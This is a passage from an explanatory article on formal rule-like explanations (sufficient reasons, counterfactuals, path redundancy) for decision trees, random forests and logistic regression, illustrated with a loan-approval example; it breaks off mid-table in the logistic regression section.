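# Rule-like explanations from decision trees, logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest neighbours

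## What counts as a rule for one prediction

A classifier is a function that takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income and debt and return "approve" or "reject". A learning algorithm usually fits the function to past cases with known outcomes, and the bank's staff may find the result hard to follow. A short rule, such as "approved because income is at least 40 and debt is at most 20", helps them and the applicant understand the decision.

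The work needed to produce such a rule depends on the type of classifier. Four types are common. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each branching point, and every path ends in a class. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples. The boundary is straight in the linear version and can curve in the kernel version, which uses a function called a kernel to measure how similar two inputs are. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and returns the majority class among the few closest to the new input.

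| Classifier | Form of the inequality | Features involved | What one can read off without further computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Ranges on single features, joined by "and" | Those on one path, often few | A rule that guarantees the class, perhaps with conditions it does not need |
| Logistic regression | One weighted sum, at least some number | Every feature with a non-zero weight | The direction and weight of each feature |
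| Linear support vector machine | One weighted sum, at least some number | Every feature with a non-zero weight | The direction and weight of each feature, but no probability |
| Kernel support vector machine | A weighted sum of similarities to stored examples, usually a curved condition | Usually all, mixed together inside the kernel | The stored examples in the formula and their weights |
| Nearest neighbours | Comparisons of distance to stored examples | All that enter the distance | The most similar past cases and their classes |

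### The applicant and two kinds of inequality

The examples use a loan applicant who earns 60 and owes 10, both in thousands, and has spent 4 years in their current job. Each feature has a domain, which is the set of values it can take. Income ranges from 0 to 100, debt from 0 to 50 and years in the job from 0 to 20. Every classifier in the examples approves this applicant.

If we plot income on one axis and debt on the other, the applicant is a point in the plane, and the classifier divides the plane by class. A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same class. Princeton University's *Decision Boundaries* notes that a region can consist of two or more parts that do not touch, and that the boundaries are the points where classes tie.

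Two kinds of condition can describe a region or a part of one. A range rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", each of which limits one feature to a range. "Income at least 40 and debt at most 20" is a range rule. A weighted inequality requires a weighted sum of several features to be at least some number, for example

income − 2 × debt ≥ 20.

The applicant passes both, since 60 − 20 = 40. Someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 30 fails the range rule but passes the weighted inequality, because the high income makes up for the debt. A reader can check a range rule one number at a time, but not a weighted inequality, because its numbers have no individual cut-offs.

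Every classifier can be written as inequalities, so this property cannot be used to sort them. Any classifier that compares a score with a cut-off is already an inequality, however long the formula for the score. Requiring straight boundaries helps little more. When a classifier compares straight-line distances to two stored points, the boundary is the perpendicular bisector between them, as Princeton University points out, so each comparison in a nearest-neighbour classifier is also a weighted inequality. Sorting by straight boundaries would therefore group nearest neighbours with logistic regression, although the two are not equally easy to read.

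Rules for one prediction differ in their inequalities and in how many features those involve. Suppose a bank records 50 features. A path through a tree may test three of them. Logistic regression has a single condition, which involves all 50 if no weight is zero. A classifier that copies the class of the single nearest case, with 1,000 rejected applicants in its memory, approves a newcomer when some approved case is at least as close as each of those 1,000. Each comparison involves all 50 features. The regions also differ in shape. The University of Toronto's *decision trees* notes contrast a tree's axis-parallel rectangles with the one straight line of logistic regression and the patchwork of separate regions that nearest neighbours produce. UBC Statistics' *Lecture 12* states that the number of regions in a tree grows linearly with the number of splits, while for nearest neighbours it grows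 combinatorially with the number of examples and features.

### Sufficient reasons

A rule that explains a prediction ought to guarantee it. The standard way to make this exact is the sufficient reason, a set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Write κ for the classifier, F for the set of all possible inputs, v for the applicant's values and c for the class that κ assigns to v. In the notation of Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, slightly simplified, a set S of features is a sufficient reason if

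∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = c.

In words, every conceivable input that agrees with the applicant on the features in S gets the same class as the applicant.

Suppose a bank considers only income and debt, and approves exactly those applicants with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 20. For an approved applicant who earns 60, income alone is not a sufficient reason for the approval, since someone with the same income but a debt of 30 is rejected. Debt alone is not sufficient either, since someone with the same debt could earn less than 40. The set {income, debt} is sufficient. If the bank instead approves whenever income minus debt is at least 5, this applicant's income is sufficient by itself, because even the largest possible debt, 50, leaves a difference of 10.

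The second case depends on the domain. If debts could run to 80, the difference could fall to −20 and income would no longer suffice. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which deals with linear models, therefore lets the other features vary "within their possible ranges". A sufficient reason is incomplete without stated domains, so the example gives three intervals as well as three numbers for the applicant.

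The definition does not refer to trees, weights or neighbours. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, start from the same observation: a classifier specifies a function from features to decisions, which describes its behaviour however it is implemented. If a tree and a support vector machine agreed on every possible input, they would have the same sufficient reasons, although the type of classifier affects how hard these are to find.

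The definition also admits some useless reasons. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that the full input is always a sufficient reason for its own class. Researchers therefore look for small sufficient reasons, and "small" can be defined in two ways.

A sufficient reason is irreducible if no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. For the bank that looks at income minus debt, {income, debt} is sufficient but reducible, because debt can be removed, while {income} is irreducible. A smallest sufficient reason has the fewest features possible, so {income} is also a smallest one. With two features, the two notions always coincide. If an irreducible reason contains both features, neither suffices alone, so no shorter reason exists.

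With a third feature, an irreducible set may not be a smallest one. Suppose the bank approves anyone with at least 3 years in the job, and also anyone with income at least 40 and debt at most 20. The applicant qualifies on both counts. The sets {years} and {income, debt} are both irreducible, but only {years} is smallest. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with the same structure and three yes/no features.

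The same paper notes that a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, so we can test whether it is irreducible by trying to remove its features one at a time. To find an irreducible reason, we can therefore start from all the features and try each in turn, discarding it if the rest still guarantee the prediction. This always works, but the order in which we try the features determines which irreducible reason we get. For this bank, discarding years first leaves {income, debt}, while discarding income and then debt leaves {years}.

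A single prediction can have many irreducible reasons. Shih and colleagues describe a classifier for university admission with four yes/no features: work experience, a first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and a good grade average. A student with all four is admitted, and any of three irreducible reasons is enough to guarantee this: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; or first application, exam and grades. Their larger case predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican there were 30 irreducible reasons, and the two shortest needed nine votes each. A reason that guarantees the prediction can therefore be long, and when there are 30 valid reasons, someone has to choose which to show.

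Terminology varies between papers. Barceló and colleagues use "abductive explanation" to mean any sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues reserve the term, shortened to AXp, for irreducible sufficient reasons and call the rest "weak". Irreducible sufficient reasons are also called "prime-implicant explanations" or PI-explanations, as in Shih's paper.

### From fixed values to ranges

A sufficient reason fixes exact values, here income = 60 and debt = 10, which is narrower than the rule most people would want. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) turns it into a range rule by replacing each equation xᵢ = vᵢ with membership in a set, xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ. For a numerical feature, Eᵢ is a range around the applicant's value. The guarantee must hold for every input inside all the ranges at once.

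*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) finds the top of a range by searching for the lowest value above the current one at which the prediction changes, then stepping back by a tiny amount. It finds the bottom the same way, searching downward. For the bank that uses the range rule, the search finds that income can fall to 40 and debt can rise to 20, which matches the bank's own rule.

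For the bank that requires income − 2 × debt ≥ 20, however, the ranges for income and debt can each be correct alone but fail when combined. With debt held at 10, income can again fall to 40, and with income held at 60, debt can again rise to 20. But an applicant who earns 40 and owes 20 scores 0 and fails. Anyone widening the second feature's range therefore has to test it against the whole range already given to the first.

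### Counterfactuals

A sufficient reason explains why an input received its class, but rejected applicants usually want to know what would have to change for them to be approved. A counterfactual is a changed input, usually the nearest one, that receives a different class. The bank's rule is "income at least 40 and debt at most 20", in whole thousands. For the approved applicant, the nearest counterfactual keeps income at 60 and raises debt from 10 to 21, a change of 11. Lowering income to 39 would also lead to rejection, but that is a change of 21.

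"Nearest" depends on the measure of distance. Ignatiev and colleagues discuss the Hamming distance, which counts how many features differ. By that count, changing income to 39, changing income to zero and changing debt to 21 are all equally small changes. With continuous features, there can be infinitely many nearest counterfactuals. Straight-line distance gives fewer, but the change tends to be spread across features. For the bank that requires income − 2 × debt ≥ 20, the nearest rejected input in whole thousands has income 55 and debt 18, which changes both features slightly.

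A counterfactual is a single point, so it doesn't guarantee the class of the points around it. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a version that works as a rule. It lists the features to change, with their new values, and the features that must stay the same. The other features can take any values, and the class will still differ from the original. Under the range rule, "debt 21" is such a rule by itself, because the application is rejected at any income. Under the weighted inequality, an applicant with a debt of 21 is rejected at an income of 60 but not at 70, so the rule must also keep income fixed.

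Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every set of changes that flips the class. Otherwise, one could flip the class while leaving every value in the reason unchanged, and the reason would not guarantee the class. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives a loan example where this matters. Alice is employed, rents her home and is a woman. The classifier accepts employed people who are male or own property, so it rejects her. The sufficient reason is that she is not male and not an owner. Changing only her gender would get her the loan, and this counterfactual shows the discrimination more directly than the sufficient reason does.

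### One prediction, the whole model and the world

The explanations so far each concern one applicant, but a description of the whole model has to cover everyone. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a local sufficient reason, which is a set of features that determines the prediction for one input, from a global one, which does so for every input. Under "income at least 40 and debt at most 20", income alone is a sufficient reason for rejecting someone who earns 30. For the applicant with income 60 and debt 10, a sufficient reason must include both features. The global reason has to cover both people, so it is also {income, debt}. If the bank also records years in the job but the rule ignores them, the global reason leaves them out, so it identifies the features that matter for at least one applicant.

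A model's individual predictions can be easy to understand even when the model as a whole is not. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes between interpreting the entire model, its parts, and single predictions. The chapter would call only very short trees and linear models with very few terms "entirely interpretable", if any models at all. A tree with 1,000 leaves is far too large to qualify, but each applicant follows only one path through it.

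The other confusion is between the model and the world. "Income at least 40 and debt at most 20" may be a perfect account of why the bank's classifier approved the applicant, but it is not evidence that people who meet those conditions repay their loans. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call explaining the model "model audit" and learning about the world "scientific inference", and insist that the two "must not be conflated". Their example is a linear model that predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese, with a weight of 0.77. That weight is a fact about the model, and can be treated as a fact about pupils only if the model predicts well and its assumptions hold. Even then, it shows an association, which may not be causal.

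*Methods Overview* describes a further difficulty called the Rashomon effect, in which several models may predict about equally well but have different interpretations. Two banks with equally good repayment records could approve the same applicant, one using a range rule and the other a weighted inequality. Each rule would be true of its own bank's model, but we could not tell from the records which rule, if either, describes borrowers.

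Sufficient reasons belong on the audit side because they quantify over every combination of values in the domain, including combinations that no real applicant has. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that an auditor may want this. It can also make reasons longer than they need to be. Liu and Lorini therefore leave impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, out of the model. With fewer inputs to guard against, a smaller set of features may suffice.

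An older way of ranking classifiers looks at the model as a whole. In the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), Alex Freitas argued that researchers should judge classifiers by comprehensibility as well as accuracy. He examined decision trees, classification rules, decision tables, nearest neighbours and Bayesian networks, but not support vector machines, which counted as black boxes. He also warned against using a model's size as the only measure of comprehensibility. The view that trees are readable and support vector machines are not remains common, and it is often right for whole models but less reliable for one prediction. For example, if a linear support vector machine approves when income minus debt is at least 5, the applicant's approval can be explained with one feature, income, while an approval by a tree for "income at least 40 and debt at most 20" needs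 two.

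## Decision trees: read the path, then remove what is not needed

A decision tree classifies an input by following one path from the first test, at the root, to a leaf, which holds a class. Any other input that has the same results on those tests reaches the same leaf, so the conditions on the path, joined by "and", form a rule that guarantees the class. Some of these conditions may be unnecessary for the guarantee, and including them can mislead the person who reads the rule.

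### The procedure on a loan tree

Suppose the bank decides with this tree:

- Debt above 20: reject.
- Otherwise, 5 or more years in the job: approve.
- Otherwise, income at least 40: approve.
- Otherwise: reject.

The applicant earns 60, owes 10 and has spent 4 years in the job. To get a rule for the approval:

1. Follow the applicant from the root to a leaf and write down the outcome of each test. Here the list reads "debt at most 20, under 5 years in the job, income at least 40".
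2. Where several tests concern the same feature, merge them into one range.
3. Pick a feature and let it take any value in its domain. Search the tree for a leaf with another class, going down every branch that the remaining conditions allow.
4. If the search finds such a leaf, restore the feature's condition. If it finds none, discard the condition for good. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other features.

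The first condition to test for removal is years in the job. Debt is still at most 20, so the search skips the high-debt branch, but it must now explore both branches of the years test. One ends in approval. The other leads to the income test, where the income condition allows only the approving branch. The search reaches no rejection, so the years condition can be removed. The debt condition must stay, because without it the search could follow the high-debt branch to a rejection. The income condition must also stay, because without it the rule would cover someone with low debt, a short time in the job and a low income, whom the bank rejects. The final rule is "approved because debt is at most 20 and income is at least 40".

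The full path would have listed "under 5 years in the job" among the grounds for approval, and the applicant might reasonably conclude that short employment had helped. In this tree, more years in the job can turn a rejection into an approval but never cause a rejection.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) give this algorithm in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, simplifying one from their earlier paper. It runs one search per feature, and each search visits a node at most once, so the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. A tree with 1,000 nodes and 50 features needs at most 50,000 visits. Explaining every path multiplies the time by the number of paths.

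The same paper also describes the task as choosing conditions that block every path ending in a rejection, which guarantees approval. This tree has two such paths. The first requires a debt above 20, and the applicant's debt blocks it. The second requires a low debt, under 5 years in the job and an income below 40, and the applicant's income blocks it. The applicant's years in the job block neither path, so the years condition drops out. In a larger tree, several features may block the same path, and then the order of removal determines which of them stays.

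The loan path tests each feature only once, so the merging step changes nothing. Merging does matter in another of the paper's examples, a published tree that predicts reoffending from age, prior offences and juvenile crimes. One path has four tests, including two on prior offences that merge into the range 2 to 3. The search then removes juvenile crimes, leaving the rule "2 or 3 prior offences and age at most 25". This rule is still narrower than necessary, because the tree makes the same prediction for anyone in that age range with 2 or more prior offences. Removing whole features is not enough to find the broader rule, so we also have to widen the remaining ranges, as the previous section described.

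Applying the procedure to all four leaves of the loan tree gives the following rules.

| Class | Conditions on the path | Conditions that guarantee the class |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Debt above 20 | Debt above 20 |
| Approve | Debt at most 20, 5 or more years | Debt at most 20, 5 or more years |
| Approve | Debt at most 20, under 5 years, income at least 40 | Debt at most 20, income at least 40 |
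| Reject | Debt at most 20, under 5 years, income below 40 | Under 5 years, income below 40 |

### Why paths contain unneeded conditions

Short rules often overlap, but a tree's paths never do, because each input follows exactly one. Someone with a debt of 10, an income of 60 and 6 years in the job satisfies both approving rules in the last column. The tree has to assign that person to one path, and it happens to test years before income. The other approving path therefore includes the condition "under 5 years" only to exclude people the tree has already approved.

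Better learning algorithms cannot always avoid this. Izza and colleagues prove that even the smallest possible tree can have a path many times longer than its explanation. For example, a bank might approve anyone who meets at least one of *m* yes/no criteria. Whichever criterion the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to approval and a "no" leaves the remaining criteria to test. The smallest tree is therefore a single chain of *m* tests, because the decision depends on every criterion and the tree must test each of them. Its longest approving path has *m* − 1 answers of "no" and a final "yes", although the final "yes" is sufficient by itself. With 20 criteria, the path has 20 conditions and the sufficient reason has one.

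The proof covers one family of functions, but the paper also describes when a tree has no redundant paths. This happens only if every class can be written as a set of rules that never overlap and contain no unnecessary conditions. The paper argues that few functions allow this, so most trees should contain some redundancy.

### How common redundant paths are

In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) measured how often paths contain unneeded features, using two tree learners on 80 public data sets. Interpretable AI is a commercial tool that searches for optimal trees, which they limited to six levels. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) grows a tree step by step and then prunes it, and it had no depth limit. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unneeded feature.

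In 2022, the same authors added trees from published work. Some came from optimal sparse decision trees (OSDT), a learner designed to produce small, readable trees, and others from textbooks and surveys. The table gives a selection from both papers. The fourth column shows the share of the input space covered by redundant paths, and the last shows the share of features on those paths that can be left out of the explanation.

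| Data set and source of the tree | Paths | Redundant paths | Share of possible inputs | Unneeded features, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, Interpretable AI | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| Lending, ITI | 254 | 69% | 80% | 25% |
| Car evaluation, Interpretable AI | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Spam e-mail, ITI | 72 | 76% | 98% | 25% |
| Handwritten digits, Interpretable AI | 61 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Letter recognition, ITI | 2,429 | 6% | 7% | 9% |
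| Tic-tac-toe, OSDT | 8 | 75% | 37% | 43% |
| Recidivism (COMPAS), OSDT | 5 | 60% | 37% | 33% |
| Reading or skipping a message, textbook | 4 | 50% | 25% | 33% |

The textbook tree in the last row has the same shape as the loan tree. It predicts that a person skips long messages, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short follow-up by a known author, the path has three conditions, but whether the message starts a thread or follows up makes no difference to the prediction.

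One path in the tic-tac-toe tree is a more extreme case. It requires X to hold the bottom-right and top-right squares but not the centre, top-left or bottom-left. The two squares that X holds are enough for the prediction, so the other three conditions are unnecessary. Optimising a tree for size therefore does not make each path as short as possible. Across four published trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of paths contained unnecessary conditions.

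All 24 trees that the 2022 paper lists from textbooks and other literature have at least one redundant path, and the share of redundant paths in a tree ranges from 11% to 80%. The trees were selected for the paper, so they can't be used to estimate how common redundancy is in textbooks generally. But they show that teachers and researchers have long published trees with redundant paths as examples of clarity.

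The measurements may make the problem look larger than it is in practice. The share of possible inputs counts every combination of feature values equally, including those that hardly ever occur, so the 98% figure for spam does not mean that 98% of real e-mails get a redundant explanation. In trees of at most six levels, an unneeded share of 16% to 25% usually amounts to one condition on a path of four to six. Removing the excess therefore often spares a reader only one condition, as it does for the loan applicant, and whether that matters depends on which condition it is.

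Removing what is not needed takes little time. On a 2020-era laptop, cleaning a whole Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it. The ITI trees were deeper and took 0.29 seconds on average to clean, with a maximum of 5.4 seconds.

### Whether the full path is good enough

Everything in the full path is true. The applicant did have under 5 years in the job, the three conditions do guarantee approval, and anyone with a drawing of the tree can check them in seconds. Izza and colleagues' case against trees also depends on defining a model as interpretable if its explanations are succinct. Someone who calls a model interpretable because a person can trace its calculations may accept all of their figures and still call trees interpretable.

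This defends the path well as a record of what the tree computed, but less well as a reason for the decision. People who ask why the bank made its decision will assume that each condition in the answer mattered. If the bank told the applicant in the fourth row of the loan table that it rejected them for "debt at most 20, under 5 years in the job and income below 40", they might think their low debt had counted against them. Izza and colleagues raise a similar worry about medicine, where unneeded conditions may keep a physician from focusing on the symptoms crucial to a diagnosis. The shorter rule also has greater coverage, meaning it applies to more cases. For example, "debt at most 20 and income at least 40" describes approved applicants with any number of years in the job.

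Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that in most cases readers could not produce an explanation shorter than the path by themselves. The paper supports this with computed redundancy in trees and in decision lists, which are ordered "if … else if" rules, so the claim about people is an inference, though a plausible one. Readers can see the redundancy in a tree with four leaves once someone points it out, but in the lending tree with 254 paths they would have to check a condition against every leaf of the other class.

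Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see good reason to use decision trees, because a computer can find exact explanations for them quickly. A bank can therefore keep the path in its records and give the applicant the shortened rule.

### Counterfactuals from the other paths

The paths that end in another class also show what would have to change. The applicant fails at least one condition on each of these paths, and changing the features in the failed conditions is enough to move the applicant onto that path. Izza and colleagues use this to list all the minimal sets of features whose change can alter the class. There can be no more of these sets than there are paths to other classes, whereas the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

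The approved applicant fails one condition on each rejecting path. Raising debt above 20 leads to the first path, and lowering income below 40 leads to the second. To find the nearest counterfactual, we move each failing feature just far enough to satisfy the path, add up the changes for each path, and choose the path with the smallest total. For this applicant, the nearest counterfactual is a debt of 21, as it was under the range rule in the previous section. The method is exact for any distance that adds up the changes feature by feature, because each path sets a separate range for each feature, so we can find the nearest point one feature at a time.

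The same method shows a rejected applicant what to change to be approved. Someone who earns 30, owes 10 and has 4 years in the job can reach one path to approval by staying another year, or the other by earning 10 more.

A person's own path can be a poor guide to what they need to change. Suppose someone earns 30, owes 30 and has 2 years in the job. The bank rejects them at the first test, so their whole path is "debt above 20". If they pay off 10 and apply again, the bank will reject them for short employment and low income. Both approving paths require a debt of at most 20, one with 5 years in the job and the other with an income of 40. The minimal changes are therefore to debt and years, or to debt and income. Izza and colleagues also define a version of counterfactuals that ignores features missing from the person's own path. Here it would report only debt, so it is unsuitable for advice.

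The same restriction can make us miss a sufficient reason. For this person, a debt of 30 guarantees rejection, but so do 2 years in the job together with an income of 30, whatever the debt. We find the second reason only if we start from the person's values on all features and discard debt first. Izza and colleagues discuss an equivalent case in the tree about messages and regard only the reason on the path as relevant to explaining that path. Someone deciding whether to pay off a debt would probably find the second reason more useful.

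### Shallow trees as short rule lists

The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path. In a tree of depth *k*, each path has at most *k* conditions, and removing the unneeded ones can only shorten it. The paths that end in "approve" give a list of rules with at most *k* conditions each, and an applicant is approved exactly when at least one of these rules holds. The other paths give a similar list for "reject". Logicians call such a list a *k*-DNF (disjunctive normal form) because the rules are joined by "or", and each rule joins at most *k* conditions by "and". The loan tree has depth 3, but after the removals its four rules have at most two conditions each and still cover every possible applicant.

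The limit holds for both classes, which matters because a bank that approves anyone who meets one of *m* criteria can explain each approval with a single condition, but must explain a rejection by saying that the applicant failed all *m*. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, in *Interpretable DNFs* (2025), therefore call a family of models interpretable only if some fixed *k* limits the length of a sufficient reason for every decision, positive or negative. They write that trees of small fixed depth are the only family in common use that meets this standard. Explanations of linear classifiers, random forests and decision lists may need more features as the total number of features grows.

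Short reasons also mean short counterfactuals. If at most *k* features are enough to guarantee each person's class, we can change an applicant's class by choosing someone with the opposite class and copying the at most *k* values that guarantee it. However, reasons can be long even when counterfactuals are short. If a classifier checks whether the number of "yes" answers is even, changing any one answer flips the result, but every sufficient reason must include all the features.

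A shallow tree guarantees short rules, but a deeper tree can have them too. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least three of five criteria. Three passes or three failures are enough to explain any decision. A tree for this policy still needs depth 5, because the decision for an applicant who passes exactly two of the first four criteria depends on the fifth. Cooper and colleagues use the general version, with 2*k* − 1 criteria and a majority of *k*, to show that limiting depth rules out some models whose explanations are just as short.

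### Where a tree stops being easy to read

In deep trees, even the shortened rules can be long. In 2022, Izza and colleagues tested ITI trees for six complex data sets. The tree for thyroid data was 48 levels deep, and one path's 40 tests reduced to five or six features, partly because a path may test the same feature many times. The largest tree had 9,969 nodes, and irreducible reasons for three of its paths still contained between 9 and 14 features. Deep trees also give readers too many reasons to choose from. In a tree for another data set, one path of ten tests had 39 irreducible reasons with two to four features each. Readers can't easily settle this by choosing the smallest, since finding a smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard even for trees.

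Some trees test weighted sums instead of single features. A branch might require income − 2 × debt ≥ 20, as the bank in the previous section did. The path is still a valid rule, but the merging step no longer produces ranges, because neither income nor debt has a cut-off of its own. The search also gets harder, because we can no longer check whether a branch is open by comparing two ranges. We have to determine whether any values of the free features satisfy all the inequalities on a path at once. For continuous features this is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, but for yes/no features it can be very hard. The algorithm of Izza and colleagues covers only trees that test one feature at a time.

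A random forest is harder to explain with a readable rule than a single tree. It consists of many trees, often 500, each grown on a random sample of the data, and it returns the class that most of them predict. An applicant follows one path through each of the 500 trees. If 300 trees approve, the conditions on any 251 of those 300 paths together guarantee the majority, so an exact range rule exists. But the rule would usually confine most of the features to narrow ranges, and few people would want to read it.

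Researchers therefore tend to replace the forest with something simpler. A surrogate is a readable model, such as a single tree, fitted to the forest's predictions or built to resemble its trees. Rule extraction collects paths from the trees and keeps a small selection. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 such methods in 11 simulations and on 67 benchmark data sets. Only six could handle classification in the available software, and the study compared these six on 39 of the data sets.

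No method was best on every measure. For classification, the rule extraction method inTrees performed best overall, with the best average rank both for agreement with the forest and for predicting the real outcomes. It takes paths from the forest, removes conditions that contribute little, and puts the most accurate rules in an ordered list, where the first rule that fits an applicant determines the prediction. Single trees fitted to the forest's predictions came next for agreement. Artificial representative trees (ART), a method that builds a new tree to resemble those in the forest, gave the most compact results, with two to five tests per tree in the classification simulations. Choosing the most typical tree from the forest gave trees with 25 to 76 splits, which are hardly easier to read than the deep trees above.

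Fidelity is the share of cases in which extracted rules give the same answer as the original classifier. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that high fidelity does not show that the rules describe how the forest decides. In one of their simulations, the class depended on whether exactly one of two features was present. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best there, but the features it used had low similarity to those the forest used. A bank that relied on such rules could give an applicant the wrong reasons for a correct decision.

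Rules from inTrees have two further limitations. The method labels and scores them using the outcomes in the training data, not the forest's predictions, so a rule may describe past borrowers better than it describes the forest. The list is also ordered, so the third rule applies only to people whom the first two do not fit. Quoted alone, that rule may cover applicants whom an earlier rule puts in a different class, so it does not guarantee even the list's prediction. A tree path does guarantee the tree's prediction, but it may include unnecessary conditions.

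If short rules are required, one can instead train a model that has them from the start. Cooper and colleagues propose nested *k*-DNFs, which arrange conditions in a grid of *k* rows and *k* columns. Each approving rule takes at most *k* conditions in total from the left end of one or more rows. This arrangement ensures that rules of at most *k* conditions can also describe the rejections. Bousdira, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide software that finds such models and report that the models matched the accuracy of random forests in their experiments.

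## Logistic regression: find the features that settle the weighted sum

Logistic regression uses every feature with a non-zero weight in every prediction and, unlike a decision tree, has no path to read. To explain an approval with fewer features, we have to find which of the applicant's values are enough to keep the weighted sum high, whatever the other values are. This is easier than the same task for a tree.

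### From a probability to one weighted inequality

Suppose the bank's model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay. The score *z* is the weighted sum of the features plus a fixed starting amount, the intercept. Each weight is a coefficient. An S-shaped curve, the logistic function, converts the score into the probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The bank approves if *p* is at least some threshold *t*. To turn this into a condition on the score, we need the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* uses the example of a probability of 0.8, where the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For the logistic function, 1 − p equals e⁻ᶻ / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so dividing *p* by 1 − p gives

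p / (1 − p) = eᶻ, and therefore z = log(p / (1 − p)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score is thus the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds for short. The log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so *p* is at least *t* exactly when

z ≥ log(t / (1 − t)).

The right-hand side is a fixed number, 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 1.39 for a threshold of 0.8. The condition is now a single inequality on the weighted sum and no longer involves the logistic curve. A stricter threshold shifts the straight boundary without tilting or bending it.

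For the loan example, let the score be

−1.8 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years.

The applicant earns 60, owes 10 and has 4 years in the job, so the score is −1.8 + 3.0 − 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. The bank uses a threshold of 0.5, so it approves anyone with a score of 0 or above. With a threshold of 0.8 it would have rejected this applicant. Multiplying the inequality by 20 gives the same rule in whole numbers:

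income − 2 × debt + 4 × years ≥ 36.

For people with exactly 4 years in the job, this is the condition "income − 2 × debt ≥ 20" from the first section.

### What a coefficient tells us about one person

A coefficient is the change in the log-odds when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each extra thousand of income multiplies the odds of repayment by e^0.05, or about 1.05. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits readable models to genetic sequences, notes that a score of +0.7 about doubles the odds of the positive class and +1.4 about quadruples them. In the loan model, an extra 14 thousand of income adds 0.7 and so doubles the odds.

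A feature's coefficient depends on its units, so ranking the features by coefficient can mislead. Here years has the largest coefficient (0.20), followed by debt (0.10) and income (0.05). If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands, its coefficient would be 0.5 and income would come first, although every prediction would stay the same. *SeqMaestro* avoids this by standardising the features before fitting, so that each coefficient refers to a change of one standard deviation. The coefficients are then comparable, but they depend on how widely each feature varies in the training data, which has nothing to do with the applicant whose result we are explaining.

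The same change in odds can also mean very different changes in probability. An extra 14 thousand of income raises this applicant's probability from 0.73 to 0.85, but nearly doubles the probability for someone with a score of −3, from 0.05 to 0.09. Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, give the effect of a small change as the coefficient times p(1 − p). Another thousand of income therefore adds about one percentage point for this applicant and about a tenth of a point for someone already at 0.98. Norton and Dowd also warn that people often read a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities, and that the two differ significantly once the baseline probability is above about 10%.

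Multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own value gives contributions of 3.0 for income, −1.0 for debt and 0.8 for years. These figures compare the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in the job. *SeqMaestro* instead measures contributions relative to an average case. If the average income were 50, this applicant's income would contribute 0.5 instead of 3.0.

Correlated features cause a different problem. The coefficient for years compares applicants with the same income and debt. It does not predict what will happen to someone who stays in their job another year, because their income and debt will probably change too. If people with longer employment tend to earn more and the bank stopped recording years, the income coefficient would absorb part of the effect of years. Norton and Dowd point out that coefficients change even when the omitted feature is unrelated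 to the others. Logistic regression can estimate each effect only relative to the variation the model leaves unexplained, so adding a useful feature makes the other coefficients larger. They conclude that a feature's odds ratio depends on the data set and on which other features are in the model.

These difficulties are serious if we want to learn about borrowers from the coefficients. They matter less for explaining the bank's decision, because the bank used these coefficients and we can calculate exactly what follows from them.

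### Ruling out the largest losses first

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, give a short method for finding a smallest sufficient reason:

1. For each feature, calculate the largest possible loss. This is how far the score would fall if the feature moved from the applicant's value to the worst value in its domain.
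2. Add up the losses and subtract the amount by which the score exceeds the cut-off. The result is the amount of loss that the explanation has to rule out.
3. Fix the feature with the largest loss at its present value, then the one with the next largest, and stop when the fixed features account for that amount.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Worst value | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
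| Debt | 10 | 50 | 0.10 × 40 = 4.0 |
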